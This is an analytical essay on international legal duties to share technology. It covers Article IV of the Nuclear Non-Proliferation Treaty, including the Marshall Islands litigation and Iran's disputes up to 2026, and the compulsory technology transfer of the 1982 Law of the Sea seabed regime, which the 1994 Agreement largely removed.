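No state has won a court judgment ordering another to honour its side of the NPT bargain. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, made the most serious attempt. In April 2014 it filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine states with nuclear weapons. Its claim concerned the duty in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, not the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

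Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six states could stay away, and they did. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary law imposed the same duty on them.

On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a disarmament duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed the cases, because the respondents could not have known, by the Court's standard, that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

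A claimant could meet that test by sending a formal complaint first. But a few months later Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear weapons and disarmament unless the other four NPT nuclear powers also consent and take part. The Marshall Islands had also sued in the United States, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not enforce Article VI.

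A claim under Article IV would face similar obstacles. The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court. A few suppliers, including Japan and Germany, have accepted the International Court's jurisdiction, so a case against one of them might get further. Even then, the claimant would have to prove that the supplier had breached the loosely worded duty to "facilitate" exchange.

### Why few states can retaliate

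An aggrieved state might instead suspend its own duties, as the law of treaties allows after a material breach. This would be a poor remedy for most NPT members. They don't want nuclear weapons, so the freedom to build them is worth little, and threatening to do so would alarm their neighbours more than the supplier that had disappointed them. A state that stopped IAEA inspections would also lose the right to import nuclear goods, because Article III bans exports without safeguards. This would worsen the lack of access it was complaining about.

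Threatening to withdraw under Article X has the same defect, even though the treaty makes leaving easy. North Korea shows when the threat works. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 the United States promised to arrange two large power reactors, and fuel oil in the meantime. Few law-abiding members have had such a generous offer. But the reactors never came into operation. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its leverage had come from a reactor and a reprocessing plant that could produce plutonium for weapons, facilities that almost no other non-nuclear member has.

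### Iran's appeal to Article IV

Iran has relied on Article IV more than any other state. It says that it has a right to enrich uranium, that other states must respect its choice to do so, and that sanctions and attacks on its nuclear sites violate its rights under the treaty. Other governments reply that the right covers only activities that conform with the rest of the NPT. According to Goodman, safeguards create a presumption that a state's programme is peaceful, but the state loses that presumption if it works in secret. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had done so.

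In 2006, while the two sides still disagreed about the interpretation, the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and then imposed sanctions. Under the UN Charter, duties to the Council prevail over rights under other treaties, so Iran would have had to comply even if its claim under Article IV was fully valid. The sanctions also turned technical cooperation into leverage over Iran by restricting IAEA assistance, and in 2007 the agency's board wholly or partly suspended 22 of 55 projects.

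A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and lifted most of the sanctions, but the United States left it in 2018. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

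Iran's president signed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement to restore UN sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China do not recognise.

### The 2026 Review Conference

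The NPT's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. They failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The last draft included a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping this language (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

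Peaceful uses did not cause the failure. A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that delegates worked through 23 paragraphs on the subject in an early draft. The fourth and last revision still had a section on peaceful uses and general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities. But the conference's president never put the text to the members for adoption, so they adopted nothing on peaceful uses. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the document would have been "very modest". It would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, including the 1995 promise of preferential treatment for non-nuclear members.

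As the session closed, the United States tried to save seven paragraphs on improving the review process by having them adopted as a separate decision. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members that their legal obligations remained in force. The next conference is due in 2031. Until then, a state with a grievance about Article IV has only preparatory meetings in place of the conference, which was already a weak forum.

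### Iran and the treaty in November 2026

After the conference, Iran took its Article IV complaint to the IAEA. In September 2026 it told the agency's board that sanctions violated its own right and developed countries' duty to cooperate, according to Young Journalists Club's *ایران در شورای حکام*. In November, according to IRIB News' *قطعنامهها درباره برنامه هستهای ایران پایان یافتهاند*, it told the technical cooperation committee that the agency had rejected some Iranian experts, that trainees could not complete their registration, that equipment for a regional project had not arrived, and that reference materials that normally took a week had been pending for months.

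Few states have stated a claim to nuclear benefits so precisely, but Article IV does not bind the IAEA, which is not a party to the NPT. Iran also cited the agency's Statute, which it said bans political conditions on assistance. The Statute bans only conditions incompatible with its own provisions, and these allow the board to suspend assistance to a member that breaks its safeguards agreement. It is fair to ask whether withholding training and reference materials is a proportionate response, but the committee can only listen to the complaint.

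Inspections in Iran are in a much worse state. Grossi said in September that inspectors had done no fieldwork there for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). In his report of 13 November, which Tabnak published in Persian in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), he stated that the IAEA could not verify Iran's uranium stocks or rule out diversion, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. Five days later he urged Iran to let inspectors back step by step, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

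Iran has also threatened to withdraw from the NPT. In January 2020 its foreign minister said Iran would consider leaving if European governments took the nuclear dispute to the Security Council. Those governments restored the UN sanctions in 2025, but in November 2026 Iran was still claiming the rights of a member.

### Broken bargain or working cooperation

BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that governments now treat the NPT's linked promises as separate, so the nuclear powers demand restraint from others while modernising their own arsenals. It says the treaty keeps its legal force but loses legitimacy. Its evidence is almost entirely about disarmament and does not show that suppliers have stopped sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The record of the IAEA's programme suggests that they haven't.

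Goodman argues the opposite. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968 and more than 30 have it today, while radiation techniques in medicine and industry have spread almost everywhere. He considers debates about rights "both bitter and pointless", and would rather governments worked on practical projects. His figures show substantial cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that Article IV produced it. As he says, most of this cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies, and suppliers had reasons to sell reactors with or without the treaty.

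The two accounts are compatible because suppliers kept the promise when it required little sacrifice, even though they would have lost almost nothing by breaking it. Selling power reactors earns them money, and contributing to the IAEA's fund is a cheap way to gain goodwill. Sharing enrichment technology would have made them less secure, and they tightened the rules on it. It is hard to find a case in which Article IV made a supplier hand over something it would have preferred to keep.

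## The 1982 seabed regime and its compulsory technology transfer

Unlike Article IV of the NPT, the Law of the Sea Convention (1982) sets payment rates and deadlines and provides for a court. It also created a mining company, the Enterprise, so that states without the technology could take part in mining. These rules, in Part XI and two annexes, cover the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the convention calls the Area. The governments that pressed for them had no deep-sea mining technology and did not expect its owners to share it out of goodwill.

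### Pardo's speech and the common heritage

On 1 November 1967, while the nuclear negotiators were still at work in Geneva, Malta's ambassador Arvid Pardo told a committee of the UN General Assembly about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore that lie on the seabed, mostly several kilometres down. Pardo relied on estimates by the writer John Mero, who calculated that nodules in the Pacific contained enough copper for 6,000 years of world consumption at the 1960 rate, compared with 40 years' worth on land. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metals worth $40 to $100.

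The United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records Pardo's argument that existing law encouraged whoever had the technical ability to appropriate the seabed. He predicted a scramble greater than the colonial one in Africa and Asia, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also warned that unrestricted mining would hold down the price of minerals that other countries exported, so a country could lose from seabed mining without taking part in it.

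Pardo wanted the General Assembly to declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that a conference of lawyers had already applied to the high seas in July 1967. Elisabeth Mann Borgese explains in her introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975) that he also wanted a treaty and a new kind of international organisation to manage the seabed's wealth for everyone.

The Assembly called for a moratorium on seabed mining in 1969. A year later it adopted a declaration that made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" (quoted in Goldie, 2024, *The Common Heritage Of Mankind*). Some delegations had complained that the expression lacked legal content, but Brazil replied, according to a 1969 United Nations record, that it should be the cornerstone of the whole regime. The critics had a point, because the phrase did not set anyone's share. A treaty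 would have to set the shares and create an organisation that could claim them on mankind's behalf.

Developing countries had wider reasons for wanting firm duties. In the 1970s they campaigned at the UN for a New International Economic Order, which would have changed the rules of trade, investment and technology in their favour. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) describes a shift in vocabulary that accompanied the campaign, from "technical cooperation" to "technology transfer". The older term had always meant whatever help a government was willing to give, while the new one implied that know-how was an economic resource and raised the question of how the world should distribute it. The campaigners tried and failed to secure an international code of conduct for technology deals and easier ways for developing countries to license inventions without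 the patent holder's consent.

The same governments had more to bargain with at the law of the sea conference, which opened in December 1973. The scholar M.C.W. Pinto, quoted by Stoll, observed that developing countries pressed for technology clauses most often when they controlled a resource they could offer in exchange. A coastal state, for example, could require foreign fleets to hand over fisheries technology as a condition of entering its waters. No state controlled the deep seabed, but the conference could create a body with the power to license mining there.

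### One area, two mines

Industrial states first proposed that this body license companies on a first-come, first-served basis and that governments share the revenue. Developing states wanted the body to do the mining itself, with companies as its partners. Stoll reports that a share of the money no longer satisfied developing states. They wanted to take part directly, mainly for political reasons and perhaps also because they hoped the skills would spread to other industries.

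The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)139* (1977) recorded that the main industrial powers, which alone had the know-how, insisted on permanent access for their own operators on the same terms as the Enterprise. The chairman of the committee that negotiated the seabed rules said in a report published by the United Nations that the distribution of technology was neither equitable nor entirely within the control of states. He said the conference had to find a way to tie those who had the technology to the new Authority.

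The compromise was the parallel system, in which private and international mines would operate side by side. It was meant to work as follows.

1. A company finds a state party to sponsor it and surveys an area large and valuable enough for two mines.
2. The company divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the International Seabed Authority its data on both, including maps, samples and the metal content of the nodules.
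3. The Authority has 45 days to choose the part it will reserve. It can take another 45 if it asks an expert to check that the data are complete.
4. The company signs a contract with the Authority and gets the exclusive right to mine the other part.
5. The Enterprise has first choice of the reserved part, alone or in a joint venture. If it declines, a developing state can apply, or a company that such a state sponsors and controls.

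The method resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company that doesn't know which part it will keep has good reason to divide the area fairly. It might still try to hide how rich one part was, and the expert would check only that it had submitted all the required data. Stoll points out that the applicant was in effect prospecting for the Enterprise. But a good site would be of little use to the Enterprise without equipment to mine it.

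### The transfer duty

Article 5 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required every mining contract to include undertakings about technology. If the Authority asked, the contractor had to make the mining technology it was using available to the Enterprise "on fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". The Authority could ask only if the Enterprise had found that it could not buy the same or equally efficient technology on the open market on such terms.

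The drafters expected contractors to say that the technology belonged to someone else. If a contractor wanted to use equipment in the Area that it did not own and that was not generally for sale, it first had to obtain the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have the equipment on the same basis. On request, the contractor also had to acquire the legal right to pass the technology on, if it could do so without substantial cost. If the contractor controlled the owner, for instance as its parent company, failing to acquire that right would count against the contractor's next application.

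"Technology" meant specialised equipment and know-how, including manuals, designs, training and the legal right to use them. This right was non-exclusive, so the contractor could keep using its own inventions and license them to others. According to Stoll, the duty covered mining technology but not transport or processing, which the Enterprise would also need in order to sell any metal.

Developing states could also receive technology, but on narrower terms. A state that applied to mine a reserved area could receive it only from the contractor that had proposed that area, and only if the Enterprise had not already requested technology from that contractor. The state could not pass the technology to a third country.

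These undertakings had to appear in every contract until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, so a contractor could not escape the duty by waiting while the Enterprise had yet to start mining. If the Enterprise still could not get the technology it needed to start, the Authority could convene the states that had access to it. Those states had to take "effective measures" to ensure that the Enterprise received the technology, and each had to take all feasible measures under its own law.

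The price was less certain than the rest. Developing countries had at first asked for the technology free of charge, which the final wording ruled out. But Stoll considers it unclear whether "fair and reasonable" meant an ordinary market price or entitled the Enterprise to preferential treatment because the convention promised it a part in mining. The drafters left this to commercial arbitrators, whom either side could ask to rule on an offer. If the arbitrators found an offer unreasonable, the contractor had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could impose a penalty.

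### Royalties and the first mine

Contractors also owed the Authority money under Article 13 of Annex III. Each paid $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year. Once commercial production began, a contractor could choose to pay 5 per cent of the market value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that. Alternatively, it could pay 2 per cent, later 4 per cent, plus a share of the profit from mining. This share rose with the rate of return, from 35 to 50 per cent until the contractor had recovered its development costs with interest, and from 40 to 70 per cent afterwards.

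Suppose a company sells $500 million of metal a year, has spent $400 million on developing its mine and earns $72 million a year from mining as the convention defines it. Under the first option, it pays $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. Under the second, it pays a charge of $10 million plus a share of its profit. Its return on investment is 18 per cent, so the Authority takes 35 per cent of the first $40 million of profit and 42.5 per cent of the remaining $32 million. The total is $37.6 million a year at first and $52 million later if profits stay the same. In an early year without profit, the company would owe only the $10 million charge.

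Independent accountants would have audited the contractor's figures, and transactions between related companies would have counted at market prices. The Authority also had to set a maximum time for reaching commercial production, so that the contractor could not put off the larger payments indefinitely.

Article 11 of Annex IV set out how to fund the Enterprise's first mine, including transport and processing. All states parties would lend half the cost without interest, in proportion to their assessed shares of the UN's regular budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and the states would guarantee that debt in the same proportions. If the mine cost $1 billion, a state that paid 10 per cent of the UN budget would lend $50 million and guarantee another $50 million.

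Each state had to deposit irrevocable promissory notes for its share of the loans within 60 days of the convention's entry into force, or within 30 days of ratifying if that was later. The Enterprise could cash the notes as it needed the money. The notes were close to the deposit D in the formula C < pL + D, although a government could still refuse to honour them. They were much firmer commitments than the IAEA's voluntary targets for technical cooperation.

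### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The convention assigned most disputes about seabed mining to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. States, the Authority and companies with contracts can appear before it. A state accepts the Chamber's jurisdiction when it joins the convention, so it cannot block a case by withholding consent, as six nuclear powers did when the Marshall Islands sued them.

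The Chamber can decide whether a contractor has kept its undertakings, and its final decisions are enforceable in the territory of every state party. The Authority could therefore pursue a defaulting company's assets in national courts. Either party can also take a dispute about the contract's interpretation to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about the convention's meaning to the Chamber. The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down the Authority's rules. These limits mattered to companies, which might have expected little sympathy from an Authority with a majority of developing states.

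On paper, this design answers nearly all of the six questions.

| | Technology transfer | Payments | The Enterprise's first mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Each contractor, with its home state in support | Each contractor | All states parties |
| How much | The mining technology it uses, at a fair and reasonable price | Fixed fees and percentages | Half the cost in loans, half in guarantees |
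| What makes it due | The Authority's request, after the Enterprise fails to find an equivalent on the market | Signing the contract, then commercial production | Joining the convention, then the Enterprise's funding schedule |
| Who claims, and where | The Authority, before the Chamber or arbitrators | The Authority, before the Chamber or arbitrators | The Authority, before the Chamber |
| Cost of default | Fines or loss of the mine | Fines or loss of the mine | The notes are already deposited; gross and persistent violators can lose membership rights |
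| State override | Barred in part, with an exception for security | Barred in part | The Enterprise's assets are immune from seizure |

The Authority's strongest sanction was to take away a contractor's right to use a mine it had built. The more the contractor had invested, the more it would lose by refusing to share. However, the Authority could suspend or terminate a contract only if the contractor persistently and wilfully committed serious violations despite warnings, or ignored a final ruling. It could fine a contractor for lesser breaches. In either case, it had to give the contractor a reasonable chance to exhaust its legal remedies first. The sanction was much weaker before a mine existed, because a contractor could give up its rights at any time without penalty.

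The least settled question was whether a government could block a transfer. Under Annex III, it could not impose conditions on a contractor that conflicted with Part XI. But Article 302 of the convention lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A contractor also had to share only what it was "legally entitled to transfer", so one facing an export ban might argue that it no longer had that right.

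### The states that could stay out

These duties did not apply to states that did not join the convention, or to companies from those states that mined without the Authority's permission. Under Article 4 of the convention's Annex III, a company can apply for permission only if a state party sponsors it. The convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and none had to come from a state with mining technology.

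Congress had already created an alternative in 1980, when it passed a law allowing American companies to obtain seabed mining licences from their own government, on the theory that mining was one of the freedoms of the high seas. A company with such a licence would not owe the Enterprise technology or a surveyed site. If enough companies mined on those terms, a competitor inside the treaty system would be at a disadvantage, and its government would have less reason to join.

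The one valuable thing states parties could withhold from outsiders was an exclusive claim to a mine site that most of the world would recognise. A bank might hesitate to finance a billion-dollar project without such a claim. But only a few industrial states had companies capable of mining, and those states could make mining without one less risky by promising to respect one another's licences. They also lost little by waiting once the prospect of quick profits had faded.

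Their absence would also have left the Enterprise short of money. The United States then paid 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so without it the Enterprise would have lacked $125 million in loans and $125 million in guarantees for a $1 billion mine. The convention directed the Authority's Assembly to deal with any shortfall by consensus, so one unwilling member could have blocked a solution.

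The drafters had thus made the consequences of default more serious without creating comparable consequences for refusing to join. Each further duty gave a technology holder another reason to stay out. Stoll mainly blames industrial countries' resistance to the seabed rules for the ten-year delay in the convention's entry into force.

### Private property, subsidy and security

When President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Law of the Sea Convention, he gave six reasons, including the "mandatory transfer of private technology". American companies had paid for the research and would have had to license the results to a competitor at a price that arbitrators might set. Know-how is hard to take back once a rival has learned it, and a licence fee may not make up for a lost technical lead.

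Defenders of the design could answer that nobody had to apply for a contract. A company that did would receive exclusive rights to minerals it did not own, and licensing its technology at a commercial price was part of what it gave in return. This argument holds up well for contractors but less well for an outside supplier with no interest in a mine site. Such a supplier could refuse to give the assurance, but then no contractor could use its equipment in the Area.

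The two sides also disagreed about whether the market would supply the technology. Industrial states originally saw no need for transfer rules because they assumed that competing suppliers would be glad to sell. Developing states feared that the few companies with the technology would control it and keep the Enterprise out. *Amendments to UNCLOS in 1994 still left in technology transfer obligations*, a page on UNCLOS Debate, a website that catalogues arguments about the convention, includes a later argument against a milder version of the duty: a buyer would fail to find equipment only if it refused to pay the market price or seemed unable to keep trade secrets. If so, the transfer duty would have helped only such buyers.

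That claim assumes real competition among suppliers, which nobody could count on in the 1970s, when only a few companies and institutes seemed capable of developing the technology. The critics had a stronger objection to who decided whether the duty applied. Under Article 5, the Enterprise, which stood to receive the technology, made the initial finding on whether the market had failed to supply it. A contractor could challenge that finding only after receiving a request for its technology. According to Stoll, specialists considered the technology available on the open market by 1995. If they were right, the Enterprise would have had little need for compulsory transfer.

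The complaint about subsidy was largely accurate. The Enterprise would receive surveyed sites, interest-free loans and state guarantees, and it would be exempt from the payments its competitors made for up to ten years after it began production. An interest-free loan of $500 million would save it $50 million a year at 10 per cent, the rate the convention used for contractors' unrecovered costs. But the Enterprise had to follow sound commercial principles and repay its loans, and it could not sell at non-commercial discounts.

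Supporters defended the help as part of the bargain. Industrial countries had proposed the parallel system themselves, and it made sense only if both sides could mine. The scholar Said Mahmoudi, whom Stoll also quotes, argued that a restricted transfer of technology was therefore foreseeable, even though some of those countries later declared it unacceptable. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, had offered to accept financing for the Enterprise and provisions on technology transfer in exchange for the parallel system. The Reagan administration correctly considered itself not bound by that offer, since the United States had signed nothing.

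UNCLOS Debate also lists the critics' argument that seabed technology could help foreign navies. This is plausible because equipment for finding and handling objects on the ocean floor has uses other than mining. Pardo made the general point in 1969, when he told the UN that often "the same techniques may be used for peaceful or military purposes". The ban on passing technology to third countries dealt with part of the danger, but it covered only transfers to developing states, and the Enterprise's own staff would come from many countries. Article 302 offered better protection, but it let the technology holder's government decide, at least initially, what was too sensitive to share.

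## The 1994 rewriting of the seabed regime and what followed

The Law of the Sea Convention opened for signature in Jamaica on 10 December 1982, and 119 delegations signed it that day. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that removed most of what they objected to, including the contractors' duty to transfer technology and the states' duty to fund the Enterprise's first mine.

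### Waiting out the convention

The holdouts had meanwhile built their own system. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed seabed mining laws similar to the American law of 1980. In August 1984, eight industrial states agreed not to license sites that another of them had already licensed. That year the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the American law, issued four exploration licences, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by Alberts and Alegría for the news site Mongabay. France and Japan kept both options open by also signing the convention. In 1987 they registered mine sites with the commission preparing for the International Seabed Authority, as did India and the Soviet Union.

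Neither system produced a mine, so the holdouts could wait without losing much. Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s, and Mero's forecast that nodules would be cheap and very profitable looked increasingly wrong. Companies gave up two of the four American licences in the 1990s.

The convention's supporters had less time, because Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993 and the convention would enter into force exactly a year later. Nearly all sixty ratifying states were developing countries. They would have had to run the Authority and pay for the Enterprise's mine without most of the governments that financed the UN.

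In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited governments to informal consultations on a compromise. His successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, continued them until June 1994. The political climate had changed since 1982. Governments were strengthening intellectual property rights in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, and Stoll notes that this affected the seabed negotiations. The preamble to the new agreement lists "market-oriented approaches" among the changes that made it necessary. The General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

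The 1994 Agreement in effect amended the seabed part of the convention, though officially it only "implements" it. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), the two must be read as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. Any state that joined the convention afterwards also accepted the Agreement. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign under a simplified procedure, which bound it after twelve months unless it objected in writing.

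Three other clauses favoured the states that had waited. The Agreement could enter into force only if at least seven states, including five developed ones, accepted it from a list of seabed investors, whereas the 1982 convention needed sixty ratifications from any states. Before ratifying, governments could apply the Agreement provisionally and sponsor companies, but only until November 1998. The Authority would also treat a mining consortium that had not registered under the convention as qualified if it had spent $30 million on research and exploration, a tenth of it on the site it wanted, and would offer it terms as good as those of registered investors.

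### Old and new rules

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors had to license their mining technology to the Enterprise on request | Section 5(2) disapplies this duty; under Section 5(1), buyers turn to the open market or joint ventures, and contractors and their sponsoring states cooperate if that fails |
| The Enterprise's first mine | States lent half the cost and guaranteed loans for the rest | Section 2(3): states have no duty to fund any mine |
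| How the Enterprise operates | Alone or with partners | Section 2(2): its first mining must be through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's privileges | No payments to the Authority for up to ten years | Section 2(4): same obligations as other contractors |
| Fees before mining | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year | Section 8: $250,000 to apply for one phase; no annual fee until commercial production |
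| Payments from mining | Fixed percentages of metal value, or a lower charge plus a share of profit | Section 8: rates within the range for similar mines on land, with the figures left to the Authority |
| Limits on output | Caps to protect producers on land | Section 6: no caps; international trade rules apply, including those on subsidies |
| Help for land producers | Compensation or other assistance | Section 7: a fund that can use only contractors' payments and voluntary gifts |
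| Later revision | A review conference that could eventually bind dissenting states | Section 4: reviews at any time, but only ordinary amendments |

The new technology clause looks much more like Article IV of the nuclear treaty. If the Enterprise or a developing state cannot obtain equipment, the Authority "may request" contractors and their sponsoring states to help it "in facilitating the acquisition". The clause is wider than the old one in one respect, because the Authority can approach all contractors on behalf of any developing state. But a contractor could answer a request by introducing the buyer to a supplier. The contractor no longer has to license its technology, and no arbitrator can rule on the price it charges.

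States also promise to "ensure" that the contractors they sponsor cooperate fully. This duty is binding, and the Authority could take a member that breaches it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. To win, the Authority would have to show how much cooperation the state should have secured, which the Agreement does not specify.

The Agreement removed the specific figures from the payment rules. It requires rates that are fair to both sides and give seabed miners neither an advantage nor a disadvantage relative to miners on land. It leaves the choice between a royalty and a mix of royalty and profit-sharing to later regulations. New rates apply to an existing contract only if the contractor agrees, so the Authority cannot raise a low rate on its own when a mine turns out to be unexpectedly rich.

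Dropping the early annual fee cost the Authority substantial revenue. Alberts and Alegría count 32 exploration contracts that the Authority has approved, one of which the contractor has renounced. Under the 1982 terms, contractors would owe $1 million a year for each of the remaining 31, or $31 million in total, although some companies would surely not have applied at that price.

The Authority's Council has 36 members, four of which represent major metal consumers. Any three of those four can now block a substantive decision. The Agreement reserved one of the four seats for the country with the largest economy in 1994, the United States.

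The 1994 changes left several parts of the bargain in place. An applicant must still offer the Authority a second site of equal estimated value. Contractors must train people from developing countries and will owe payments once they start mining. The Seabed Disputes Chamber also kept its jurisdiction.

### Rescued or emptied

One argument that the Agreement rescued the convention is that it brought in major industrial states. Germany, Italy, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had all joined by the end of 1997, and the convention now has 172 parties. Without them, two groups of states could have licensed the same sites under rival rules. The convention's other parts, on navigation, fishing and coastal waters, would also have lacked the support of most maritime powers. The mining company that developing countries gave up had no money, and there was no urgent demand for what it would have produced.

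Critics can reply that only private companies kept their half of the parallel system intact. The Enterprise kept its claim to reserved sites but lost the loans and technology it needed to use them. Reserved sites are therefore most useful to those who already have capital and equipment, such as the companies the system was supposed to balance.

The rescue argument is convincing on funding, because the largest contributors to the UN would not have joined while the duty to lend remained. It is weaker on technology, because negotiators removed the contractor's duty to license altogether when they could have kept it and let independent arbitrators, instead of the Enterprise, decide whether the market had failed.

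They also made their concessions before the United States, the main holdout, was bound. It signed the Agreement the day after its adoption and took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998, but the Senate has never approved either treaty. The rule about seven investor states ensured that some of the holdouts would join, but did not require the United States to be one of them.

### The Enterprise without a mine

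No commercial seabed mine operates anywhere, and no company has applied to the Authority to open one, according to Alberts and Alegría. The payments in Section 8 have therefore never fallen due, and the Authority has no mining income to distribute.

The Authority has not agreed on how to divide income from seabed mining either. In *Deep Sea Mining In 2026*, a briefing for the law firm A&O Shearman, Koch (2026) lists benefit-sharing among the issues still open after the Council's March session. Under the Agreement, the Authority must consider recommendations on sharing from its Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The committee must include the five largest contributors to the Authority's budget until the Authority can cover its expenses from other income. So far, developing countries have received mainly training places and scientific data.

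The Enterprise exists only as a set of duties carried out by the Authority's secretariat. In 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise on reserved sites in the Pacific, but the Council decided the following year that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim director-general, spoke at the Council's meeting that month. The 1994 Agreement requires the Secretary-General to appoint a staff member as interim director-general to oversee the Enterprise's work until it becomes independent.

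The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when another operator's mine is approved or when someone applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Enterprise, which was set up to mine for everyone, therefore cannot begin until a competitor or partner acts first. Before granting independence, the Council must also find that the joint venture accords with "sound commercial principles".

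The Agreement does protect the Enterprise's sites while it waits. If the Enterprise leaves a reserved area unused for 15 years, the contractor that contributed the area can apply for it, but must offer the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years run from the site's reservation or the Enterprise's independence, whichever is later. Because the Enterprise is not yet independent, the period has not started. For minerals other than nodules, later regulations let applicants offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20 per cent in a future joint venture instead of a site. This gives the Enterprise a definite share of any mine, but the applicant may never build one.

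### Reserved sites and small sponsors

Private companies have used developing states' right to apply for reserved areas. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, received a contract in 2011, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), sponsored by Tonga, received one in 2012. Both companies, however, are subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC) of Canada (Mondaq, *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*). Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Together they cover roughly an eighth of the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract there.

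The convention reserves these sites for companies under the effective control of a developing state or its nationals. This condition is easy to meet if registration in Nauru is enough, but a wholly owned Canadian subsidiary should fail it if control means ownership and the power to make decisions. The Authority accepted the companies, but its members have not settled what counts as effective control. In July 2026 the Netherlands proposed that a standard be in place before the Council considers any application to mine.

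Under this arrangement, a small state can collect fees from a company without risking its own capital. But the amount depends on a private agreement between the government and the company, and other developing countries have no claim under it.

Nauru also worried about what it might owe if a mine went wrong. At its suggestion, the Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber in 2010 to explain what sponsoring states are liable for. In its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the Chamber said that a sponsor's responsibility "to ensure" compliance is an obligation of conduct. A state has to pass suitable laws, supervise the company and use due diligence. It also has direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach and making sure the company assesses environmental effects.

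The Chamber held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same responsibilities. Otherwise, companies might register in whichever developing country had the weakest rules, much as shipowners choose flags of convenience. A sponsor that has exercised due diligence is not liable for the company's failures, even if the company cannot pay for the damage. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority might set up a trust fund to cover it.

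The opinion probably also limits the 1994 technology clause, which uses the same verb, "ensure". A state that must ensure its contractors' cooperation could meet this duty with a suitable law and reasonable supervision, even if the Enterprise received nothing. NORI signed its contract less than six months after the opinion.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

The companies then needed rules for mining itself. The Authority has been working on these regulations, known as the Mining Code, since 2014. Under section 1(15) of the Agreement, a state with a company that intends to apply to mine can require the Council to finish the rules within two years of its request. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan under the convention's general principles and whatever rules exist.

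Nauru made such a request in June 2021 on behalf of NORI. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline and then missed its own new target of 2025. Governments disagreed about what the clause required. The words "provisionally approve" suggest that the Council must approve an application, but "consider" would be superfluous if it could not refuse. Nobody has tested either reading, because NORI never filed an application with the Authority.

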